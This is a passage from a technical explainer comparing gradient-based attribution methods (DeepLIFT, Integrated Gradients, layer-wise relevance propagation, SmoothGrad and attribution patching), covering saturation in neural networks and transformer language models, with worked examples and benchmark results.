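Integrated Gradients (IG) averages gradients at many points between the reference input and the actual input. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, uses only those two inputs. It runs the network once on each and records every unit's activation. It then makes a single backward pass, replacing each unit's slope with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input.

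### Multipliers and their rules

Write Δx for the difference between a value x in the two runs. If C is the part of a later change Δt that DeepLIFT attributes to Δx, the multiplier is

m(x, t) = C / Δx

A multiplier resembles a partial derivative, but it covers the whole step from the reference. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If the units y₁, y₂, … lie between x and t, then

m(x, t) = Σⱼ m(x, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t)

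This chain rule makes a single backward pass sufficient. The score of an input feature is its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

Two rules provide the multipliers within a layer.

- **Linear rule:** for y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the multiplier of xᵢ is its weight wᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels and receives no score.
- **Rescale rule:** for a unit y = g(z) with a single input z, the whole of Δy must come from Δz, so the multiplier is Δy/Δz. If Δz is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

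Under both rules, the contributions to a unit sum to that unit's change from its reference activation. The chain rule preserves this total from layer to layer, so the input scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The following calculation uses the saturated network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

1. The ReLU receives 1 at the reference and −1 at the input, a change of −2. Its output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1.
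2. Its multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5, although its slope at the input is 0.
3. The weight from the ReLU to y is −1, and so is the weight from each input to the ReLU. Each input's multiplier is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5.
4. Each input has changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

IG gives the same scores, as it always does for networks with one hidden layer. On the straight line from reference to input, each hidden unit's input changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average slope equals its total change in output divided by its total change in input. With more layers, DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios across successive units, whereas IG averages the products of the units' slopes. SmoothDiff takes a similar shortcut to approximate SmoothGrad. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Rescale as a layer-wise version of IG that should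 give similar results when there are few layers.

Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with Integrated Gradients on image and text classifiers and found that the two agreed closely, except on an LSTM. They recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation of Integrated Gradients where it applies. They also show that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with a different derivative at each nonlinearity, so programmers can implement it by overriding those derivatives.

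### A threshold at 10

Gradient × input can also give misleading attributions just after a unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU with a bias of −10, y = max(0, x − 10), and a reference of 0.

| x | y | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT multiplier | DeepLIFT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | 2 |
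| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

As x passes 10, gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10, and a contribution of −10 from the bias makes up the difference. DeepLIFT's score rises continuously from 0 because it equals the change in the output. (IG would give the same score, as would any complete method when there is only one input.)

The same mechanism can soften the kinks that make gradients unstable. Suppose a ReLU's input z is −5 at the reference. Its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as z crosses zero, but its multiplier for positive z is z/(z + 5), which rises from 0.02 at z = 0.1 to 0.5 at z = 5. The further the reference input is from the kink, the more gradual the change.

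This protection disappears if the reference value is exactly at the kink. The multiplier is then z/z = 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the slope. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-zero reference puts every unit at its kink. DeepLIFT then reduces to gradient × input, as Ancona and colleagues prove, and has the same jumps.

DeepLIFT does not remove the effect of a fine ripple across the path from reference to input either. For the function a + b + 0.01·sin(1000(a − b)), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the sine's input is 0 at both points. DeepLIFT therefore uses the sine's derivative and scores a at 11 and b at −9, the same scores IG gives.

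Ancona and colleagues also found problems on Inception v3, a large network. All four methods they classed as gradient-based, including DeepLIFT and IG, were poor at predicting the sign of a feature's effect and produced speckled maps. There is therefore a strong case that DeepLIFT remedies the problems caused by saturation and thresholds, but little evidence that it fixes noisy maps.

### Dividing a minimum

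The Rescale rule can give all the credit to one input when the output depends on two. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the smaller of two positive inputs:

o = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂)

With reference (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the ReLU receives 3 from i₁ and −1 from i₂. Its input and output are both 2, so Rescale gives it a multiplier of 1, and the contributions to its output are 3 from i₁ and −1 from i₂. The network subtracts this output from i₁, which leaves i₁ with an attribution of 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂ with 1. The smaller input therefore receives all of the attribution, as it does under IG with the same reference.

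The division can also be discontinuous, even though DeepLIFT's total is continuous. On this function, as with gradient × input, all the credit moves to the other input as soon as that input becomes the smaller one.

An alternative rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit. It adds them in both orders and averages the resulting changes in output.

1. If the positive part comes first, the ReLU's input rises from 0 to 3 and its output rises by 3. If it comes second, the input rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises by 2. The average is 2.5.
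2. If the negative part comes first, the input falls from 0 to −1 and the output stays at 0. If it comes second, the input falls from 3 to 2 and the output falls by 1. The average is −0.5.
3. The score of i₁ is therefore 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the score of i₂ is −(−0.5) = 0.5.

Each input then receives half the minimum, regardless of which input is smaller, so the jump disappears as well. Averaging over orders comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. RevealCancel applies this averaging at each unit to two groups of contributions, which takes far less computation than trying every order of the input features.

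RevealCancel can also bring out noise that Rescale suppresses. Suppose a ReLU has a threshold of 10 and receives 12 from one feature and −5 from another. The total of 7 is below the threshold, so Rescale gives both features 0. RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1, because 12 alone would have exceeded the threshold by 2. If these inputs are just background fluctuations, the two scores add noise to the attribution map even though they sum to zero.

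If the features do oppose each other, however, attributions of zero leave out their opposing effects. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a heart-attack predictor in which chest pain raises the estimated risk, but pain that worsens with breathing lowers it. The paper's example unit is max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂), with both features equal to 1 and a reference of zeros. Its output is 0, and both Rescale and the gradient give 0 to each feature, while RevealCancel gives 0.45 to x₁ and −0.45 to x₂.

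Dejl and colleagues argue that even these scores understate the conflict, because without x₂ the output would be 0.9. They developed a method that tracks positive and negative influences separately. They report that, on average, 49% of the neurons in their multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) had conflicts that gradient-based methods miss. However, a conflict in one neuron may barely affect the final prediction.

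### Choosing a reference for DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested these rules on simulated DNA, where they knew which parts of each sequence should matter. They generated sequences of 200 letters, with probabilities of 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. In some sequences, they inserted up to three copies of a motif, a short pattern that a protein binds to. The proteins were GATA1 and TAL1. The network had three outputs, one each for the presence of the GATA1 motif, the TAL1 motif and both together.

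Gradient × input showed the threshold problem. A motif's attribution score jumped when the match reached a log-odds score of about 7, then hardly differed between strong matches and weaker ones, so some weak matches received too much credit. IG and DeepLIFT scores increased more gradually.

The output for both motifs behaves somewhat like a minimum, since neither motif is enough alone. On this output, gradient × input, IG and Rescale sometimes missed TAL1 entirely. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. Also using it in the convolutional layers made the scores noisier, which Shrikumar and colleagues attribute to motif detectors that had not fired.

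RevealCancel also did best on MNIST, in a test that erases pixels to turn one digit into another. Switching some layers to Rescale made the results worse. The best rule therefore depends on the task and the layer.

The reference matters at least as much. The network receives each letter as four numbers, one per letter of the alphabet, so an A is (1, 0, 0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) as the reference at every position. A linear unit with weight w for each letter shows what this achieves. After adding up the four numbers, an A receives

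w_A − (0.3·w_A + 0.2·w_C + 0.2·w_G + 0.3·w_T)

which is its weight minus the average weight of a background letter. If all four weights are 5, the choice of letter makes no difference and the score is 0. An all-zero reference would give 5, because it compares the A with no letter at all.

However, a position in a real sequence can't hold 0.3 of an A. Shrikumar and colleagues also obtained sensible results by shuffling each sequence several times and averaging the scores over these references. The shuffled references are real sequences with the same letters, but each one requires its own backward pass, so DeepLIFT loses some of its speed advantage.

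Recent work still treats the reference as the main choice. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses an observed network record as the reference instead of a vector of zeros, and leaves the Rescale rule unchanged. Because DeepLIFT evaluates the model only at the input and the reference, a discrete field such as a protocol number never takes a meaningless in-between value, as it could under IG.

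*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, warns that attributions depend on the chosen reference, such as a blank patch. It recommends trying several references and comparing the results with IG or occlusion. Sarpong and Commey want every study to report its reference and its propagation rule. This seems a reasonable minimum, since either can change the ranking of features.

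### Two networks with the same outputs

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom and showed with the following pair that DeepLIFT violates it:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, because their expressions could differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are then 0. At the input (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), both networks output 1.

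| Network | Gradient × input | IG | DeepLIFT (Rescale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| g | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5, which halves both contributions. In g, 1 is subtracted inside the first ReLU, which reduces only the contribution of x₁, from 3 to 2. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1.

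DeepLIFT's scores for g differ from those of IG because DeepLIFT uses only the activations at the endpoints, not those in between. On the straight line to (3, 1), the input to g's outer ReLU first falls to −1/3 and becomes positive only at the halfway point. The ReLU's average slope is therefore 0.5, while the ratio of its total output change to its total input change is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the violation occurs because the chain rule fails for finite differences. That explanation does not work for a single input, because the intermediate differences cancel and completeness determines the score. The violation arises when several inputs share a unit and the network's layout determines how much of the unit's change is assigned to each.

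They object that training could produce either of two equivalent networks, and that which one it produces should not affect an explanation. The objection is fair if the goal is to explain the function, but an engineer who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output may welcome an explanation that depends on the network's layout. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list the axiom among those common in the literature and note that SmoothGrad satisfies it.

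### Products and gates

DeepLIFT's original rules do not cover units that multiply two values, such as the gates of an LSTM. Ancona and colleagues give the example

max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂)

At (2, 1), with a reference of zeros, both factors are 1 and so is the output. If the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative of a product, each factor's multiplier is the value of the other, which is 1. Both inputs then score 1, so the total is twice the actual change in output and completeness fails. IG gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT did not produce meaningful results on LSTMs and advise against using this version on them.

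A rule for products can restore the total. For y = ab, the change from the reference values a⁰ and b⁰ is

Δy = b⁰·Δa + a⁰·Δb + Δa·Δb

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) gives half of the last term to each factor, as the Shapley value does. In the example, each factor goes from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5 and the total is correct.

Kakati and Puhan extended the rule to products of three factors and applied it to VMamba, an image classifier that reads an image as several sequences. Their scores summed to the change in the logit, to within rounding error. When they replaced highly ranked pixels with the mean colour, their method did better than every alternative they tried, including IG. When they used a blurred version of the pixels instead, its advantage over the main competing method disappeared. The totals were exact in both tests, which supports their view that completeness is an accounting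 property and does not establish faithfulness.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and co-workers introduced in 2015, also replaces the derivative with its own backward rules. It starts with the output score, termed relevance, and each unit divides its relevance among its inputs. Under the basic ε rule, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

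where zⱼ is the total input of unit j, including its bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

In a ReLU network, this rule gives gradient × input as ε goes to zero. Suppose the relevance of unit j equals its activation times its gradient gⱼ. If the unit is on, its activation is zⱼ, which cancels the denominator and leaves xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. If it is off, it passes back nothing under either method. Summing over j gives xᵢ times its gradient, so the same relation holds at each layer down to the input. Shrikumar and colleagues showed the equivalence in 2016. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives it again and recommends the gradient version, which needs no ε.

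Basic LRP therefore does not remedy saturation or shattering. In the saturated network at (1, 1), it assigns all the relevance to the output's bias and none to the inputs. The equivalence also qualifies the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP violates implementation invariance. The ε rule gives (3, −1) for both of their networks, but if it leaves the biases out of the denominators, it gives the two networks different scores, the same ones as DeepLIFT.

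Other LRP rules are designed to reduce noise. A larger ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. The γ rule increases the weight of positive contributions. The β rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, and with β = 0, only positive ones receive relevance. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says that the ε and γ rules remove some noise, but describes the need to tune such settings to each dataset as a drawback.

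Two applied papers make a stronger claim. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022) describes the β rule as robust to gradient shattering because of its normalisation, and *ECQx* (2021), a paper on network compression, says something similar. Both mention this in passing while explaining their choice of method.

The claim has a plausible mechanism. Suppose a ReLU receives contributions of 3 and −2.99, so its output is 0.01, and its relevance is also 0.01. The basic rule passes back 3 and −2.99, but both drop abruptly to zero if the second contribution changes to −3.01. With β = 0, the first input gets 0.01 and the second gets nothing, so little changes when the unit switches off.

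*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) shows that if the relevance at the output is 1 and β = 0, LRP scores are never negative and sum to at most 1, whatever the size of the weights. The paper's bound for gradients grows with the product of the layers' weight norms. Because the LRP bound doesn't depend on the weights, it is easier to guarantee that an average of LRP scores over noisy copies of an input is accurate. The guarantee is far weaker when β is positive. For β = 1, the setting in *ECQx*, and 16 layers, the formula allows scores to span a range of about 3 billion. The bounds also limit only how large the scores can be, whereas shattering concerns how much the gradients at nearby inputs differ.

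Passing back only positive shares can also erase information. For example, suppose each layer of a network has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts at one output unit is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Starting from the other output unit gives almost the same map, so the map is very stable but carries little information about the chosen class.

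*When Explanations Lie* (2019) applied sanity checks on real networks to LRP, DeepLIFT and six other methods with modified backward passes, and only DeepLIFT passed. One check replaces trained weights with random ones, starting at the top of the network, and tests whether the attribution map changes. Binder and colleagues say their theory explains LRP's low sensitivity to this check, and they regard LRP's independence from the size of the weights as a form of robustness. But a map that hardly changes when the upper layers become random contains little information about what those layers had learned.

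## Saturation and smoothing in language models

Most of the evidence on saturation and noisy gradients comes from image classifiers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer updates these vectors using attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block, a small fully connected network that processes each position separately. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute a logit for every possible next token.

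### Smooth units and rescaled vectors

Transformers usually use smooth units instead of ReLUs. GELU, a common one, computes z·Φ(z), where Φ is the same normal probability as in the SmoothGrad formulas. Its slope never jumps, so the network has no linear regions, and the shattering theorem, which counts units that are on or off, does not apply directly. But, as with softplus, smoothness doesn't guarantee a stable gradient. The slope of a GELU goes from −0.13 at z = −1.4 to 1.13 at z = 1.4, so changing z by 1 or 2 can still change the gradient a lot. A GELU can also saturate, since its slope is about −0.000007 at z = −5.

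Transformers also create a flat direction when they rescale each vector to a standard length before most layers. Doubling the vector leaves the rescaled result unchanged, so gradient × input always sums to zero over the vector's entries. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), with length 5, and the score is its first entry after rescaling to length 1, which is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying by the entries gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 rather than the score of 0.6. Several attribution methods for transformers therefore treat the length as a constant during the backward pass, which gives attributions of 0.6 and 0.

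### A saturated attention head

An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. Multiplying the query by a key gives that position a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Explaining the logit instead of the probability does not avoid this softmax, because the network applies it before computing the logit.

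Take a head with two positions, where queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query is 2 and the keys are 5 and 0, so the scores are 10 and 0. The values are 1 and 0, so the output equals the weight w on the first position:

w = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.99995

The derivative of w with respect to the first score is w(1 − w), or 0.000045, and with respect to the first key it is twice that, 0.00009. Replacing the first key with −1, a key from some other text, lowers the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12, so the output falls by 0.88. The gradient predicts a fall of 6 · 0.00009, or about 0.0005, which is roughly 1,600 times too small.

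The gradient with respect to the first value is 0.99995, which is exactly right. Gradients in a saturated head are therefore good evidence of what the head copies, but they reveal almost nothing about why it attended to that position.

The factor w(1 − w) has the same form as the output softmax factor, but it can also change the ranking of the features because each attention head has its own factor. A feature that acts through a saturated head can drop below one that acts through an unsaturated head.

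### Attribution patching and its repairs

Researchers often try to identify which components of a language model produced an answer. In activation patching, they run the model on a base prompt and on a source prompt with a different answer. They then rerun the base prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the source run, and measure the change in the output, for instance in the difference between the two answers' logits. Each component requires a separate forward pass.

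Attribution patching, which became popular in 2023, estimates all these changes from one backward pass:

estimated fall in ℓ = (h_base − h_source) · ∂ℓ/∂h

where h is the component's activation, ℓ is the logit difference, and the derivative comes from the base run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that this is gradient × input under another name. The source activation serves as the reference. Attribution patching therefore fails on the key in the example, where it gives 0.0005 instead of 0.88.

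In 2024, Kramár and co-workers proposed a fix called AtP*. When it replaces a query or key, it recomputes the softmax with the new scores and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, the weight falls by 0.88 and the output's derivative with respect to the weight is 1, so the estimate is exact. In a full model, everything after the attention weights is still a linear approximation. AtP* also addresses a separate problem: when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a small error in either one is large relative to the total. To address this, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer each time.

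Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov took the other route in the same year. Their EAP-IG method averages the gradient at several points between the embeddings of the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients (IG) does, and multiplies the average by the difference in activation. Edin and co-workers, who proposed the newer method GIM, claim that saturated attention is a major reason gradient-based attribution fails in language models. GIM divides the attention scores by 2 in the backward pass only, which makes the softmax less saturated.

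For the replaced key, the methods give these estimates.

| Method | Estimated fall in output |
|---|---|
| Actual replacement | 0.88 |
| Gradient at the base key | 0.0005 |
| Gradient at the base key, scores halved (GIM) | 0.04 |
| Gradient at the source key | 1.26 |
| Average gradient, 5 points | 0.72 |
| Average gradient, 10 points | 0.81 |
| Softmax recomputed (AtP*) | 0.88 |

The averages use evenly spaced keys between −1 and 5, whereas EAP-IG would vary the embeddings. Five points are too few because the slope is concentrated near the source end of the path. Halving the scores raises the estimate more than 70-fold, but the estimate still misses most of the effect.

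Arora and colleagues call the EAP-IG formula technically incorrect as the field applies it to single components. It multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in activation, which assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate along the path. For example, if the activation is α² at position α and the output is the square of the activation, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the formula gives 2/3. The conductance method from *How Important Is a Neuron?* multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step and adds up the results, which gives 1. In practice the two versions agree closely on most tasks, so the error seems to matter little.

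### A gap on arithmetic

Arora and colleagues compared many of these methods in September 2026. They used a public benchmark for finding the components behind a model's answers, and added tasks of their own. The main measure is the circuit performance ratio (CPR). To compute it, they keep the k highest-ranked components as they are in the base run, replace all others with their source values, and record the logit difference ℓ_k. Faithfulness at k is then

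F(k) = (ℓ_k − ℓ_0) / (ℓ_all − ℓ_0)

which is 0 when they replace everything and 1 when they replace nothing. CPR is the area under F as the share of components they keep goes from 0.1% to 100%. It can exceed 1, because replacing components that work against the answer makes the logit difference larger than in the intact model.

The table shows results for attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B. The agreement tasks require a verb that matches its subject, and the arithmetic tasks involve plain addition and sums over months, weekdays and hours.

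| Method | Agreement (4 tasks) | Addition | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.10–1.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| IG | 1.10–1.27 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.09–1.27 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| AttnLRP | 1.09–1.25 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| Node Pruning | 1.01–1.12 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| DBM | 1.04–1.26 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
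| Matryoshka | 1.12–1.65 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
| Random ranking | 0.21–0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Gradient × input practically ties with IG on agreement, but on arithmetic it does slightly worse than a random ranking.

Expected Gradients evaluates the gradient at one random point on the path per example. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. Node Pruning, DBM and Matryoshka attribution learn a mask over the components by gradient descent. Node Pruning and DBM each optimize for a mask of a certain sparsity, while Matryoshka attribution draws a new number k at every training step, keeps roughly the top k components, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the base answer.

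After one step of plain gradient descent from zero, Matryoshka attribution's scores are on average proportional to IG scores minus their mean, with the gradient at position t on the path weighted by 6t(1 − t). That weight is zero at both ends of the path, including the base prompt, where gradient × input takes its only gradient. A version with this reweighting but without the learning scored 1.24, 1.06, 1.12 and 0.73 on the arithmetic tasks, about the same as IG, so the improvement over IG comes from further training.

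This training optimises nearly the same quantity that CPR measures, although on separate prompts. It is therefore a good way to find a set of components that suffices for a task, but its lead over IG comes partly from this overlap. It also produces one ranking for a whole dataset, whereas an attribution usually explains a single prediction.

### Is the gap due to saturation?

Arora and colleagues mention the claim by Edin and co-workers when they define GIM, but they do not attribute the arithmetic gap to saturation when they discuss their results. Their tables still contain some relevant evidence.

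Where the gradient is taken matters. Expected Gradients and gradient × input both used one backward pass per example and the same total number of passes, so the gap between them cannot come from a larger computing budget. On the original benchmark's addition and subtraction tasks, ranking components by the measured effect of replacing each one scored 1.21 and 1.20, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for gradient × input. The gradient at the base prompt is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of replacement, as one would expect under saturation.

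The results were different on another task, in which Llama had to decide which of two names completes a sentence. Actual replacement scored only 0.42, while IG with ten steps scored 1.52. This resembles the failure of occlusion on redundant inputs. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of single replacements would have had the same problem.

The number of steps matters too. The following scores are averages over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task.

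| Method | Backward passes per example | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0.46 |
| IG, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 |
| IG, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 |
| IG, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1.31 |
| RelP+QK | 1 | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 |

Five steps may miss a slope near the source prompt that ten steps catch, as in the example with the key. But a gradient that fluctuates along the path could produce the same pattern. (For connections between components instead of whole components, going from five to ten steps raised the average only from 1.56 to 1.61.)

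The evidence so far supports saturation in a broad sense but does not single out the attention softmax. AttnLRP works like gradient × input with a modified backward pass. It holds the length in the rescaling step fixed, replaces each smooth unit with multiplication by a constant, and gives each factor in a product half the credit, but it leaves the softmax unchanged. In the saturated head, it would give half the output's credit to the value and send the other half into the softmax, where nearly all of it vanishes. Yet AttnLRP scored 1.21 on addition and 1.19 on subtraction, while GIM, which softens the softmax, scored 1.21 on both.

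RelP+QK, a variant that Arora and colleagues built for comparison, differs from AttnLRP mainly in that it doesn't halve the credit in attention. It scored 0.28 and 0.31 on the same two tasks. This suggests the rival explanation that gradients count products too often, as gradient × input did for the product ab at (1, 1). An early MLP block feeds the queries, keys and values of every later layer, so the excess can grow with depth. Averaging gradients along a path also removes this excess, since the IG scores for ab sum to the correct total. The success of IG on arithmetic therefore doesn't show whether the problem is saturation or overcounting.

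Arora and colleagues also found that the weaker gradient-based methods disagree with theirs about MLP blocks but not about attention heads. A few badly misplaced blocks could account for the whole gap in CPR, which measures F at 50% and 100% of the components but at no point in between. If an indispensable block falls in the lower half of the ranking, F can stay near zero until all the components are restored. The interval from 50% to 100% then contributes an area of (0 + 1)/2 · 0.5 = 0.25, however well the method ranked the other components. A score of 0.14 is thus compatible with a mostly sensible ranking.

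Ranking individual MLP neurons instead eliminated the CPR gap. Gradient × input scored 1.00 to 1.60 on the arithmetic tasks and IG 0.99 to 1.41. These gradients pass through the same kind of attention layers, so a general failure at saturated softmaxes should have shown up here too. A gap remains on compactness, a measure that rewards small sets of components that preserve the right answer, where gradient × input scored 0.27 to 0.38 and IG 0.49 to 0.55. Plotting the gradient of each MLP block along the path between the prompts would show directly whether it is flat at the base prompt.

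The benchmark tables also list AtP and its repaired version, AtP*. Where both have a score, they never differ by more than 0.03. This is a weak test of the repair, which applies to replaced queries and keys, because the benchmark ranks whole heads and MLP blocks. AtP is short for attribution patching and should be the same method as gradient × input, but it scored far higher, with 0.95 on addition and 0.94 on subtraction. The two rows presumably come from different implementations.

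### Attributing to words instead of components

IG has no such lead in ranking the words of a prompt. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets, one for predicting the last word of a passage and one for translating from German. They replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. Gradient × input was clearly better in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, IG with 20 points on its path was clearly better in one, and the other five were practically tied.

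The largest difference was on Gemma-3 1B, where gradient × input scored 1.56 on the first dataset and IG scored 0.69 (larger drops are better). Semantic Scope, the length of the gradient of the target logit with respect to a token's embedding, did about as well as gradient × input. Local gradients would probably do worse than this if saturation were common at the level of whole words. But removing a token by setting its embedding to zero creates an input that is not text, and a path that ends in zero vectors may be particularly poor.

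In the other study, too, the ranking of methods depends on how components are removed. AttnLRP and Expected Gradients were close when Arora and colleagues gave components their source values, but AttnLRP did much better when they set components to zero. Expected Gradients averages along a path to the source prompt, so there is no particular reason to expect it to predict what happens at zero.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate real mistakes by language models. They attributed the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a correct alternative to the words in the prompt. They included a failure only if inserting the alternative corrected the model's output and the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the alternative's. About 200 of 926 failures met these criteria, and the attributions were informative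 for some of them but not others. AttnLRP is practical here because it takes less compute than a path method. One set of prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and a 30-step path would take 30 backward passes over each prompt.

### Noise and paths between words

A photograph with faint grain or lower brightness is still recognisable as a photograph, but text has no comparable intermediate states. The point halfway between the embeddings of "three" and "seven" is generally not the embedding of any token. IG on embeddings therefore uses gradients at inputs the model never received in training. Completeness still holds, but how the attribution is divided among words depends partly on the model's behaviour at points that don't correspond to any text. In 2021, Sanyal and Ren proposed a version of IG whose path stays close to the embeddings of real words. Using a source prompt as the reference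 at least ensures that both ends of the path are real text.

Random noise has a different limitation because it will hardly ever turn one word into another. Suppose embeddings have 2,048 entries, each drawn independently with standard deviation r. Two tokens are then typically √(2 · 2,048) · r = 64r apart, so a noisy copy of one becomes closer to the other only if it moves more than 32r towards it. That is 160 standard deviations for noise with σ = 0.2r, and 32 for noise as strong as the embedding itself (σ = r). Real embeddings form clusters, so close synonyms may be nearer than this.

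SmoothGrad therefore measures how sensitive the output is around the current word, and gives little information about how the output would change if a different word replaced it. In the saturated head, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the first key raises the average slope with respect to the score from 0.000045 to about 0.0003. This raises the predicted effect of the swap to 0.004, still far below 0.88.

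SmoothGrad requires a choice in text that hardly arises in images. For each token, it produces a gradient with one entry per embedding dimension, which must be reduced to a single score. Summing the entries is not meaningful, because the axes of the embedding space are arbitrary. For example, if a token's gradient is (3, −3), the sum is 0. Rotating the space by 45 degrees and adjusting the next weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged but turns the gradient into (4.24, 0), which sums to 4.24. The rotation does not change the gradient's length or its dot product with the embedding. As with absolute values, the result also depends on whether the length is taken before or after averaging over the noisy copies.

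### SmoothGrad on text

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, used SmoothGrad to compare language models with brain recordings. Eight people had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a scanner, one word every half second. The researchers fed the same text to five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and fitted a linear map from the models' internal vectors to the recorded brain activity. They then attributed the map's squared prediction error to the words in the context, and did the same for the models' error in predicting the next word.

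They ran gradient × input, IG and SmoothGrad, and based their main results on IG. The words that mattered for predicting brain activity were largely different from those that mattered for predicting the next word. Next-word prediction relied heavily on the beginning and end of the context, while brain prediction drew on a broader stretch of recent words. SmoothGrad serves here as a check on these findings. Even if all three methods agreed, that would not show that noise averaging improved the attributions. Comparing SmoothGrad with gradient × input would not isolate the effect of smoothing either, because the two methods also differ in whether they multiply by the embedding.

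Using an error as the target adds another possible source of saturation, because the squared error is flat where the prediction is right. If a recorded value is 1, a model that predicts 0.99 has an error gradient of only −0.02, although raising the prediction from 0 to 0.99 removed nearly all the error. Gradients at the actual text, with or without noise, would give little credit to the words responsible, while IG would credit them with the full reduction. How much this matters in the brain study depends on how often its predictions come that close to the recorded values.

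There is very little direct evidence on whether SmoothGrad works on text. Arora and colleagues did not use it as a baseline, and Liu and colleagues cited it but left it out of their main comparison. A useful test would rank the tokens of a prompt by gradient length, with and without noise averaging, at several noise levels. It would then measure the effect of swapping the top-ranked tokens for other real words, so that both the removal and the reference use only text inputs.

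## Whether smoother attributions are more faithful

Averaging gradients gives cleaner and steadier maps. The usual reason for trusting those maps more fits into a short argument:

1. The fluctuations in the raw gradient carry no information about the network's decision.
2. Averaging removes the fluctuations and little else.
3. The smoothed map therefore matches what the network computes better than the raw map does.

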